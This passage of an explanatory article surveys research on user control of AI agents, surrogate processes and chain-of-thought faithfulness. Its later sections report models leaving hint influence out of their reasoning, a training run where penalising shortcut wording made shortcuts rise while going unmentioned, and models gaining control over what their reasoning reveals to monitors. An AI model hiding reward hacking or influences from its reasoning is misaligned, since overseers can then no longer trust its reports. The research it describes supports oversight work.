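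The researchers also wanted different amounts of control at different times. In the 90-minute sessions, most gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, they kept more steps for themselves, such as reading papers closely and working out the main idea. So short lab studies may underestimate how much control people want over work they care about.

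### Does reviewing a plan lead to better results?

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent carried out six simulated tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, check and correct each action as the agent took it, do both, or do neither. These are the shares of tasks that ended correctly:

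| What the user could do | All six tasks | Exchanging currency | Setting an alarm | Planning a trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Check each action | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Edit the plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Both | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

The overall differences were not statistically significant, and the individual tasks help explain why. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, although the agent could take only one action per step. The plan always failed unless someone split that step, which few people did. The alarm plan was already correct, so editing could only make it worse. The trip plan was also correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People could catch that mistake by checking the action, but not by editing the plan.

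Seeing the plan didn't help people judge it. At least 80% of those who couldn't edit the currency plan trusted it to give a correct result, though it never gave one. People who could edit plans were less confident in them, and people who checked actions were less confident in the execution. Both kinds of involvement also took more mental effort.

The agent's limit of one action per step is unusual, and its model is now very old. Participants also couldn't return to the plan once execution had started, which both Cocoa and Magentic-UI allow. Even so, the study is a good reason not to assume that a plan is sound because somebody approved it.

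Mozannar and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a simulated user, a language model that had a human-written solution plan. On 162 test questions, their agent succeeded 30.3% of the time alone and 51.9% of the time with the simulated user's help. The agent asked for help on only 10% of the tasks, but the simulated user supplied the final answer on 18% of the tasks, when the agent produced none. The simulated user also had a solution plan from the start, whereas the participants in the study by He and colleagues had to find the faults on their own. Reviewing a plan probably helps most when the reviewer has information the agent lacks, as with the laptop charger.

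### Pausing at choices that belong to the user

Some choices appear only after the agent has started work. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind or low-vision shopper who asked an agent for the cheapest sparkling water. Several products tied for the lowest price but had different flavours and ratings, and the agent picked one without mentioning the others. Asking about the goal beforehand would not have revealed the tie, because the agent first had to search the shop.

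The shopper was one of four people who used an agent for a week. The agent reported completing 484 tasks, but 182 of them depended on a preference or detail that the user hadn't given. Follow-up interviews covered a sample of tasks, and in 95% of the sampled cases with a missing preference or detail, participants had been unaware of the alternatives.

Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that decides at each step whether to pause:

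1. Morae takes any actions needed to reveal the options, such as sorting products by price.
2. It checks whether several options fit the request, or whether the request lacks a necessary detail.
3. If so, it checks whether it has enough information for the user to choose, and collects more if it doesn't.
4. It then pauses and presents the choice as buttons or text fields that work with a screen reader. If nothing is unclear, it carries on.

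Ten blind or low-vision people tried nine tasks on a shopping site, a calendar and a document editor. They compared Morae with OpenAI's Operator and with TaxyAI, the open-source agent on which Morae is based:

| Average per participant | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched their preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Completion time in seconds | 129 | 87 | 56 |

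All these differences between Morae and the other agents were statistically significant, but pausing may not explain all of the improvement. Morae also played sounds as it clicked and typed, while Operator showed its work through streamed screenshots that a screen reader couldn't read.

Morae also pauses at the wrong time fairly often. In a separate test, about 60% of its pauses came at the right step, and it made about 70% of the pauses it should have. On tasks that needed no pause, it succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 56% for Operator.

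Morae looks for unclear preferences, so it can miss actions that need permission. In the flight example, the agent might have seen only one working way to pay and found nothing unclear. Magentic-UI's "action guards" would be more likely to catch this because they look for actions that are harmful or hard to undo. Its developers label each type of action in advance, so the agent always asks before uploading a file, for example, and never before scrolling. For a click, which could do almost anything, a language model judges whether it needs the user's approval.

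### Taking over and going back

Magentic-UI shows the browser it is using, and the user can pause the agent, click on something themselves and hand control back. Finished steps collapse into a history with screenshots. Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people use it for three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Participants stepped in to correct errors, such as the agent choosing Monday prices after being told to use a weekend day.

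Four participants wanted to change a completed step and run the task again from there. Cocoa already allows this, and one of its users found it easier than searching back through a chat for the point where things went wrong. Rerunning a step works well when the result is a list of papers, but it cannot undo a pizza order or a sent email.

People didn't always fix the problems they noticed. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five were enough. Another saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

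A history of the agent's actions may also mislead users who do read it. In the field study by Peng and colleagues, participants had an action log, but several tasks looked complete when the agent had failed.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, which took work to configure, or by turning off permission checks, which was usually unsafe.

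In March 2026 the company introduced another option, auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude makes the permission decisions itself in this mode, while safeguards check its actions before they run. All users could choose it by July, and in August it became the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Enterprise customers still had to turn it on.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* justifies the change partly by noting that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to Hyrax, a blog that summarised Anthropic's results, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only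 about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue made the testers worse at catching dangerous commands, but they missed about five in six even at the start, so showing fewer prompts would solve only part of the problem. Some testers may not have understood what a command would do, and a prompt that explained its effects might have helped them more.

The classifier still let 116 dangerous commands through. It also addresses only part of process alignment, because a command can be safe without being what the user wants. For example, paying for a flight with the wrong card might not look dangerous.

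People seem to pay more attention to plans. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of them. A rejection may only mean that the user wanted a change, and the alarm task shows that a change can make a good plan worse. Still, people have a better chance to object to a plan than to a long series of commands.

### When people want less control

Several of Magentic-UI's users thought it asked for too many approvals. Six of the 12 saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, and three found it excessive to have to approve a change to the plan that they had requested themselves. Users were more willing to be interrupted for payments, emails and subscriptions. One said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose" of using it.

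Constant supervision is even less practical when several agents are running. Many of the participants wanted to leave tasks running in the background, but when they came back, some found it hard to work out what had happened. Two suggested a summary of where each task stood.

An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four Claude Code sessions at once and checks on them when necessary. He goes back to reviewing the agent's work himself when it affects other teams. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). But these customers chose to use it, so they may already have differed from the others.

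The right amount of control also varies between people. One of Morae's users was happy to let the agent proceed alone but thought other blind users would want more pauses, and suggested a setting for this. Peng and colleagues propose scoring each step by how much it needs a pause, so that a payment would trigger one more readily than scrolling. They also propose learning each user's threshold from their behaviour. This could backfire, though, because the agent might learn to stop pausing for a user who approves everything out of habit.

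## What is a surrogate process, and does it help users?

A surrogate process is a simplified account of one way to produce an AI's output. Users can edit the account to change the output. In studies, people mostly say that such accounts help them understand the output and feel in control of it. There is much less evidence that the accounts help people work faster or get better results, and many people would rather type a new instruction than edit anything.

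### An account the user can change

Editing a plan is possible only if the AI can state its steps before it acts. A model that turns a request straight into a picture or a program may have no such plan to show. For these cases, Terry and colleagues suggest working backwards from the output. Their 2023 paper defines a surrogate process as a "separately derived, but more easily controllable representation" of the AI's actual process. It works like this:

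1. The AI produces an output from the user's request.
2. The system works out a simpler way to reach that output, or one close to it, and shows this to the user.
3. The user edits the simpler version.
4. The system generates the output again from the edited version.

The name comes from surrogate models, simple models that stand in for complex ones. Terry and colleagues give the example of LIME, a technique that explains a single prediction. LIME changes the input in small ways, records how the complex model's answer changes, and fits a simple model to the results. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, LIME might show that the applicant's debts counted most heavily against them.

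But a bank employee who thinks the debts counted too much can't correct this through LIME, because changing a weight in the simple model doesn't change the bank's model. An account that people can read but not edit is therefore an explanation, not a surrogate process. Comments in a program are usually explanations too, but they become a surrogate process if editing a comment makes the AI rewrite the code.

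### Counting space missions

Terry and colleagues' main example is an Excel add-in from *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023). The user types a request, and OpenAI's code-writing model Codex turns it into a short Python program. The add-in runs the program and puts the result in the spreadsheet. It also translates the program into numbered steps in plain English, and never displays the Python.

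Liu and colleagues describe a journalist, Sherry, who has a table of about 20 astronauts and wants each one's average mission length. One column gives the astronaut's total hours in space, and another lists their missions, separated by commas. She types "calculate average mission length". A new column appears with some blank cells, along with two steps. The first step creates the column, and the second gives the calculation as "column 'Space Flight (hr)' divided by count 'STS' from column 'Missions'".

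The program counted missions by counting occurrences of "STS", NASA's label for space shuttle flights. Astronauts who had never flown on the shuttle therefore got a count of zero, and dividing by zero left their cells blank. Sherry changes the second step to count the commas and add 1. The add-in then joins the edited steps into a new request, and Codex writes a new program.

Besides the blank cells, there were wrong averages that were harder to notice. Joseph Acaba had spent 3,307 hours in space on one shuttle mission and one Soyuz mission, an average of 1,653.5 hours. Counting "STS" misses the Soyuz mission and gives an average of 3,307. That number might not look wrong in a column of large numbers, but anyone who reads the second step can see why it is wrong.

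The steps describe the Python program, not what happened inside Codex when it wrote the program. Sherry can see from them that the program counts "STS", but not why Codex chose that method. She doesn't need to know why, because the program alone determines the numbers in her spreadsheet.

### Steps that double as commands

Liu and colleagues call their approach grounded abstraction matching. Abstraction matching is the problem of phrasing a request at a level of detail the system can handle reliably. Sherry could ask for an average or spell out the division, but she can't know in advance which will work. Stock examples don't help much. Microsoft's assistant Cortana suggested asking "What's on my calendar tomorrow?", but users couldn't tell whether it could also check their boss's calendar. The add-in's examples are "grounded" because they come from the program it generated for the user's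 own request.

Each step therefore has to explain the program to the user and work as a command to Codex, and these aims sometimes conflict. Codex handled the programming term "string" well, but most spreadsheet users wouldn't know that it means a piece of text, so the researchers used "text" after checking that it worked with Codex. Python also counts positions from zero, so a request for the item in position 1 returned the second item. The add-in added 1 to positions before displaying them and subtracted 1 before sending them back to Codex.

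A fixed set of rules translated the code into steps, but Codex translated the steps back into code, which was less predictable. When the researchers resubmitted steps without changing them, the new program gave the same output about 85% of the time, both for 126 requests based on online questions about spreadsheets and for 191 requests from people in their study. Editing one step might therefore also change something the user was happy with, so it is worth reading the new steps as well as the new result.

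### The study of 24 spreadsheet users

Liu and colleagues gave 12 people this add-in and another 12 a version without the translated steps. The second version instead let users write their own steps, state what kind of result they expected, and tick a box to confirm that their request didn't rely on background knowledge. The study therefore compared the surrogate process with good prompting advice, a harder test than comparing it with an empty text box.

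The participants had up to 15 minutes for each of three tasks: counting New Orleans's Super Bowl wins, calculating average mission lengths, and checking which houses met three criteria. All of them completed every task.

| Average per participant | Steps translated from the code | Steps written by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Time for all three tasks | 32 min 38 s | 27 min 51 s |
| Requests sent, Super Bowl task | 3.2 | 2.3 |
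| Requests sent, astronaut task | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Requests sent, house task | 4.5 | 2.4 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, nor were the differences in workload and usability ratings. With only 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Participants also thought aloud as they worked, which makes the times hard to interpret. Because everybody finished, the study couldn't show whether the steps help people succeed at tasks they would otherwise fail.

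The groups did differ in how they recovered from mistakes. In the Super Bowl task, Codex sometimes counted games played in New Orleans instead of games won by the New Orleans team. One participant noticed straight away that the steps referred to the "Host City" column and redirected the add-in to the "Winner" column. In the house task, Codex often checked only one or two of the three criteria. People who could see this from the steps tended to keep the partial answer and build on it. Across all tasks, they did this 19 times, compared with 7 times in the other group. People in that group more often tried to break the problem down again themselves or wrote something closer to code.

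The overall pattern of rewriting differed significantly between the groups, but two problems weaken this result. The two researchers who classified the rewrites initially agreed on only 57% of them and settled the rest through discussion. The statistical test also treated the rewrites as independent, although the same person often wrote several, so it probably overstates how certain the difference is.

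In interviews, participants said the steps helped them check results and made them more confident. Seven of the 12 reused wording from the steps in their own requests. One person with little programming experience said they had learned "what it wants me to say", which gave the paper its title. These comments show that people valued the steps, but not that the steps made anyone more effective or that the extra confidence was justified.

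Terry and colleagues mention only the favourable comments, that the steps helped with understanding and debugging, and treat them as evidence that alignment features are valuable. They leave out that the group with the steps was no faster.

The study is also old enough that a current model would probably count the missions correctly the first time, leaving Sherry with nothing to repair. Surrogates may now be more useful for longer programs, but the study provides little evidence about them because it used tables of about 25 rows and programs of a few lines. Most participants also had some programming experience, which may have made the steps easier to follow.

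### Would people rather type an instruction?

The add-in's rules covered only part of one Python library. Newer tools use a language model to write the simplified account, so they can handle almost any code. In *Exploring Direct Instruction and Summary-Mediated Prompting in LLM-Assisted Code Modification*, Tang, Smith and colleagues (2025) let 15 developers change code by editing a short summary of it or by typing an instruction. The developers favoured instructions for simple or urgent changes, and summaries when the code was unfamiliar or they would have to maintain it.

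A larger study by some of the same researchers suggests that editing by hand is a serious obstacle. In *NaturalEdit* (Tang, Meininger and colleagues, 2025), 20 developers used two versions of a tool. In the simpler version, they could edit a summary of the code by hand or bypass it with a direct instruction. They bypassed the summary for 95 of 111 changes, and one developer called editing it "cumbersome and taking significant effort".

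The researchers say the simpler version is comparable to the spreadsheet add-in. The comparison is fairly loose, since the simpler version showed a paragraph instead of numbered steps, and its users were programmers who could read the code, while Sherry had no code to read.

In the full version of NaturalEdit, the developer can type an instruction such as "Group the results by the users' email domain" instead of rewriting the summary. The tool then proposes a change to the summary with the new words highlighted, and the developer can correct it before the tool changes the code. With this version, developers made 72 of 104 changes through the summary.

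| | Simpler version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct | 81.7% | 95.0% |
| Average time in minutes | 19.3 | 20.9 |
| Median rating for sense of control, out of 7 | 5 | 6 |

The difference in control was significant, but the differences in time and workload were not. The higher share of correct tasks is the best sign so far that a surrogate can improve results, but Tang and colleagues give no significance test for it. The full version also had other features, such as highlighting the code that each phrase described, so the proposed edits may not have caused the improvement.

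The proposals sometimes resolved an ambiguity before it reached the code. When one developer asked for the "best" value of a score, the tool changed this to the "highest". In another case, the summary showed that the tool would hard-code abbreviations for particular months instead of using a general rule for dates. But developers accepted 58 of 79 changed summaries without refining them. The tool may usually have been right, or developers may have skimmed the proposals, as many people do with specifications. The researchers' records don't show which explanation is correct.

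On two standard tests of code editing, with no people involved, going through a summary was on average 1.9% less accurate than following the instruction directly. Most errors arose because the summary omitted or simplified something important, such as a boundary condition. The summary method did 0.5% better than the direct method with brief, vague instructions, but 4.5% worse with detailed ones. A surrogate is therefore probably most useful when the user hasn't yet said exactly what they want.

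The benefit of a surrogate process also depends on whether the user can check the result another way. For changes to a chart or a page, the developers preferred direct instructions because they could look at the outcome. They used the summary more for calculations behind the scenes, where running the program wasn't enough to show that the result was right.

Some people won't read the explanation at all if the code is on the screen. In the pilot of *Flowcode* (2026), a flowchart tool for people learning to program, users tended to skip it and go straight to the code. The developers responded by revealing the explanation one step at a time.

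### Keeping a small edit small

An edit is easier to trust if it doesn't change the rest of the output. *Enhancing Code Generation via Bidirectional Comment-Level Mutual Grounding* (Di and Zhang, 2025) describes PING, which writes a comment above each statement in a program. If the user edits a comment, PING regenerates the code from that point on and keeps everything before it.

In the paper's example, a program should count the 1s in a number's binary form and give the total in binary. For 1000, it should return 110 (binary for six), but it adds up the decimal digits and returns 1. The comment on the faulty line reads "Convert N to a string", so the user changes it to ask for a conversion to binary, and PING finds the right Python functions.

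Twelve programmers succeeded more often and worked faster with PING than with GitHub Copilot. The size of each gain is unclear because the abstract gives 16.7% for speed and 10.5% for success, while the introduction swaps these figures. PING is an exception to the pattern of surrogates that save no time. Its comments are attached to single lines, so users may spend less effort finding where to edit.

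*Flowco* (2025) applies a similar idea to data analysis. It represents an analysis as a graph of connected steps, and the user can edit a step's description, requirements or code. When a step's requirements change, Flowco regenerates the steps that depend on it.

Small edits still require the user to find the mistake and describe the correction. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) presents STEPS, a tool that does for database queries roughly what the Excel add-in does for spreadsheets. Its developers first tested it with a simulated user who always found the wrong step and described the right one perfectly. Real users got less accurate results, though still more accurate than with competing tools. In a three-person pilot for a successor, *SQLucid* (2024), participants found it slow to check written explanations against the database, especially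 when several tables were involved. Sherry could check the steps more easily because her data was next to them.

### Editing a model's reasoning

Some systems let users edit the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This fits the definition of a surrogate process less neatly, because the model produces the text on the way to the answer and nobody derives it afterwards. (Whether the text reflects how the model actually reaches its answer is another matter.)

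Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, built Hippo, which rearranges this reasoning into a tree of topics. Users can add, rewrite or delete branches, and Hippo pauses to ask about things only the user would know. The model then answers on the basis of the edited reasoning. Sixteen people used Hippo for one personal dilemma, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food, and an editable plain-text version for another:

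| Average rating out of 7 | Plain text | Hippo |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Confidence in their own decision | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.5 | 6.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in satisfaction, though the difference in confidence was only barely so. The plain text was editable too, so being able to edit wasn't enough by itself. One participant said of the plain text, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start."

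Even with Hippo, people rarely changed the tree unless the system asked them a question. One participant answered a question by explaining that their friend tended to "gaslight", and was pleased when the final advice covered this. A chatbot could have got the same information by asking before it answered. Much of Hippo's benefit may come from its questions, which are a form of specification alignment. The study doesn't separate their effect from that of the tree.

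*Deep Interaction* (2026) describes a similar feature that invited users are trying out on a public AI platform. When someone edits the reasoning from an earlier round of a conversation, the model works only from the request and the edited text. The developers assume that the text contains whatever mattered in the conversation, or that users will add what is missing.

*VERS* (2026) goes further and changes the model's internal state. The method produces a written explanation of that state partway through the model's reasoning. When someone edits the explanation, the method converts the difference between the two versions into a small change to the state. One test used 200 pieces of correct reasoning, at points where the model had continued without hesitating. Adding doubt to the explanation raised the share of cases in which the model began its next paragraph with an expression of doubt from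 8.8% to 35.1%. A random change of the same size to the state had no such effect.

This comes closer to a surrogate for the model than the spreadsheet steps do, because the text represents something inside the model, and editing it changes what the model does next. But the control is still crude. An edit telling the model to continue, made just before points where it had stopped to reconsider, reduced expressions of doubt only from 96.5% to 74.2%. Stronger changes suppressed doubt regardless of what the edited text said.

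## When does a simplified account misrepresent what the AI did?

A simplified account misleads when people rely on it for something it wasn't built to show. Numbered steps can describe a program correctly without revealing why the AI wrote it that way. People can use them to check the program, but not to predict what the AI will write next. The reasoning that many chatbots display is harder to judge because it often contains useful information about how the model reached its answer but regularly leaves out things that changed it.

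### Three things an account can match

An account of an AI's work can accurately describe the output, the computation that produced it, or the effect of an edit. It can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

Anthropic researchers found an example in 2025, when they traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, which involves carrying the 1. That method also gives 95, but the model hadn't used it.

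The account might still give users a way to control the model. A user who told the model to use the school method without carrying would probably get 85, the answer the edited steps imply.

The spreadsheet add-in has different strengths. Its steps come from the program by fixed rules, so they should describe the program correctly, but they predict the effect of an edit less well:

| Account | Matches the output? | Matches the model's computation? | Predicts the effect of an edit? |
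|---|---|---|---|
| School addition, for 36 + 59 | Yes | No | Probably |
| The add-in's steps, for a short program | Yes, for code its rules cover | Not meant to | Not always: even unedited steps gave the same output only about 85% of the time |

Liu and colleagues wrote that their steps show people how to ask for what the system has just done, and are not intended to explain why the model did it.

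The add-in works out what type of data each expression holds before describing it, so that the description matches the output. In Python, square brackets can pick out a column of a table or the first character of a piece of text, and a translation based on the symbols alone would describe both in the same way.

The risk is greater when the system producing the account never looks at the program. Terry and colleagues accept that a surrogate process inferred from the output may lose some fidelity. Suppose every astronaut in the journalist's table had flown only on the space shuttle. Counting "STS" would then give the same column as counting commas and adding one. A system working backwards from that column could show her the comma rule when the program had counted "STS". She would find out only when she added somebody who had flown on a Soyuz.

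The 85% figure has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues counted two programs as equivalent if they gave the same output on the table in question, though the programs might differ on rows that were not in the table. Comparing the code itself was too strict because Codex sometimes added a harmless command to print the table.

### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should not rely on approximate explanations for important decisions. An explanation that matched a model completely could replace the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader usually can't tell which cases those are.

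Rudin also pointed out that an explanation can predict a model's results while giving the wrong reasons for them. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history, an explanation could approximate its scores using race, because race is correlated with both in the data. Someone reading that explanation could wrongly conclude that COMPAS took race into account. Rudin recommended building models that people can understand directly, and argued that these are often just as accurate for such decisions.

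In partial reply, Terry and colleagues argue that people can understand a system at several levels and that useful control often doesn't require the lowest one. They note that researchers needed considerable effort to work out how even a one-layer network does modular arithmetic (the kind used on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2). If users had to wait for that sort of understanding, they would have no control over large models.

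This seems right for the journalist, who only needs correct averages, but it is a poor reply to a defendant, who has no corrected output to look at and needs to know whether the score used something it shouldn't have. A bank customer who is refused a loan has much the same problem with LIME, which may list their debts as the main reason when the model relied on something correlated with debt.

The spreadsheet add-in also partly follows Rudin's recommendation. Codex is opaque, but it writes a short program that anyone who can read Python could fully check. When an AI can provide a readable program instead of making each decision itself, users may not need an explanation of the AI.

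### How researchers test written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model reads this reasoning as it writes, so the reasoning is connected to the answer, but the model may also be influenced by things it never writes down. The chain of thought may therefore be an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer, although people naturally treat it as a full one.

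Researchers can test the connection by interfering with the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If the model gives the same answer with half its reasoning removed, the missing half probably didn't matter much. These experiments suggested that faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, as well as on the model.

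Another common test uses hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets it up like this:

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, but begin with "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" and a randomly chosen option that the model didn't pick the first time.
3. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the professor's answer.
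4. They check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The third step matters because an explanation needn't mention a hint that didn't affect the answer. The step isn't perfect, since models sometimes change their answers for no obvious reason. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions twice without a hint and changes its answer on six of them. By chance, about two of those changes would be to any given wrong option. If the model switches to the hinted option 22 times when it sees the hint, the hint probably caused about 20 of those switches.

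Anthropic ran a test of this kind in its 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, using six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Reasoning that omitted the hints tended to be longer, so the models weren't leaving them out to save space. Further training that rewarded correct answers made Claude mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

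Both models are now old. Reasoning models seem to be an improvement. *Lie to Me* cites a study in which three of them were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason, but that study used only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer.

### What a missing hint means

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead the model to look harder for reasons to choose option C, and the model might then choose C because of them. Its written reasoning would be incomplete, but the steps would still have affected the answer. A model may also repeat the professor's opinion without being influenced by it, so searching the text for the hint can mislead whether or not the hint appears.

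This is a fair criticism of hint tests as a measure of whether the written steps matter, but it is less reassuring for users. Someone choosing between two medicines would want to know that the AI changed its recommendation after reading an advertisement, even if the medical reasons it gave were sincere.

When an AI's reasoning mentions improper influences only some of the time, a mention is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers depend on an improper influence, and the reasoning mentions it in a quarter of those cases and never by mistake. The user sees a warning in five cases. The reasoning looks clean in the other 95, but 15 of those answers still depend on the influence, so clean reasoning lowers the chance of a problem only from 20% to about 16%.

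Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. A monitor that catches some problems is useful to a developer with other safeguards, but the reasoning has to meet a higher standard if a user treats it as a complete explanation.

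Many products show a summary instead of the full reasoning, and the summary can lose further information. If an influence on the answer appears in the reasoning 25% of the time and the summary keeps 80% of those mentions, the user will see it only 20% of the time. A summary can also make the reasoning look more orderly than it was by leaving out false starts or doubts that the user might have wanted to know about.

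### Penalising what a model writes

A developer who sees a model write about taking a shortcut, a way of scoring well without properly doing the task, might want to penalise the model for what it wrote. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) analyses a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was not part of any released model.

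The relevant passage, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes at length, gives these changes between the start and end of the run:

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Wording about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown. If the features of the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. On the same scale, the number mentioned in the reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number left out rose from 11 to 46.

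In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, though the evidence is one small run and one comparison. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

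The finding is a problem for interface designers, who may have innocent reasons to want tidier reasoning. If users complain that the displayed text is rambling or alarming, a company could train the model to write reasoning that people like. Nobody has shown that this would have the same effect as Google's penalty, but it would reward the model for writing for an audience. It would be safer not to train the model on how its reasoning reads, and to have a separate model write the summary that users see.

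### Is written reasoning becoming less informative?

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how several stages of building a model affect how much its reasoning reveals. They couldn't measure this directly for every model, so they used two indirect measures. One is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, because a model that can do this has less need to put its thinking into words. The other is how far a model can control what its reasoning contains when told to.

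Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and some changes to the network's design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers make them more capable.

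The trend isn't uniform. Cheng points out that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any model current in autumn 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet.

Training may be able to make a model's reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages the reasoning to contain as much information as possible about the output that follows. The method doesn't use a list of bad behaviours or feedback from a monitor, so the model isn't trained to pass a particular monitor's checks. When the researchers had deliberately made models' reasoning harder to read, the method substantially restored how informative it was. The method also made the behaviour of unaltered models easier to predict on three safety benchmarks.

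This method aims for reasoning that predicts the output well, which is slightly different from an accurate history of the computation. Such reasoning is useful to a monitor, and probably to a user, whether or not it describes every influence on the model. The school method of addition is useful in a similar way.

Some newer models do part of their reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read as text, so a monitor has to examine those numbers directly or translate them into words. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared how well a monitor could detect reliance on a hint in these models and in models that write out their reasoning. Detection depended more on the task and on the monitor's access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written. This result is more encouraging for developers than for users,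 who normally have no access to the internals and can read only what the product displays.

### How people react to explanations

Explanations tend to make people trust an AI more, including when it is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. When the model explained its answers, people relied more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the model supplied sources.

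In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, also from 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how often a model was right when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. This is worrying because Anthropic found that reasoning which leaves out a hint tends to be longer.

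Both experiments used explanations that accompany an answer, and people may react differently to the raw reasoning a model writes before answering. Raw reasoning often includes doubts and reversals, which might make readers more cautious, as contradictions did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. If so, a summary that removes the doubts and reversals could leave users more confident and less able to spot an error.

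Steyvers and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to change the wording of explanations to reflect the model's confidence. Participants' confidence then came closer to the model's accuracy, and participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### What an interface should call these accounts

A label such as "How the AI reached this answer" promises a match with the computation, which almost no current product can guarantee. Designers could use labels that describe where the account came from:

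| What the user sees | Accurate label | Misleading label |
|---|---|---|
| Steps translated from a program by fixed rules | What this program does | How the AI understood you |
| A method worked out from the finished result | One way to get this result | How the AI made this |
| Text the model wrote before answering | The model's working notes | Why the AI chose this answer |
| A shorter version of that text | Summary of the model's notes | The AI's reasoning |

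When a user edits an account and the system regenerates the output from scratch, the user needs more than a label. The add-in could have highlighted every changed cell so the journalist could see whether her edit had unintentionally altered the results for other astronauts.

For a coding agent, the interface can also show a log of the commands that ran, provided the surrounding software, not the agent, records them. If the agent's notes mention only reading a file but the log contains a command to delete it, the user knows to believe the log, although the log doesn't show why the agent deleted the file.

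## What helps people check AI output?

People check AI output best when the check is quick and would expose a mistake. Running a program or opening a cited page can do this. An explanation of how the AI reached its answer usually doesn't reveal mistakes, and it often makes people more willing to accept the answer whether or not it is right.

### Why checking is hard

AI can produce work faster than anyone can read it. Terry and colleagues mention research on music generation in which the amount of output sometimes overwhelmed users.

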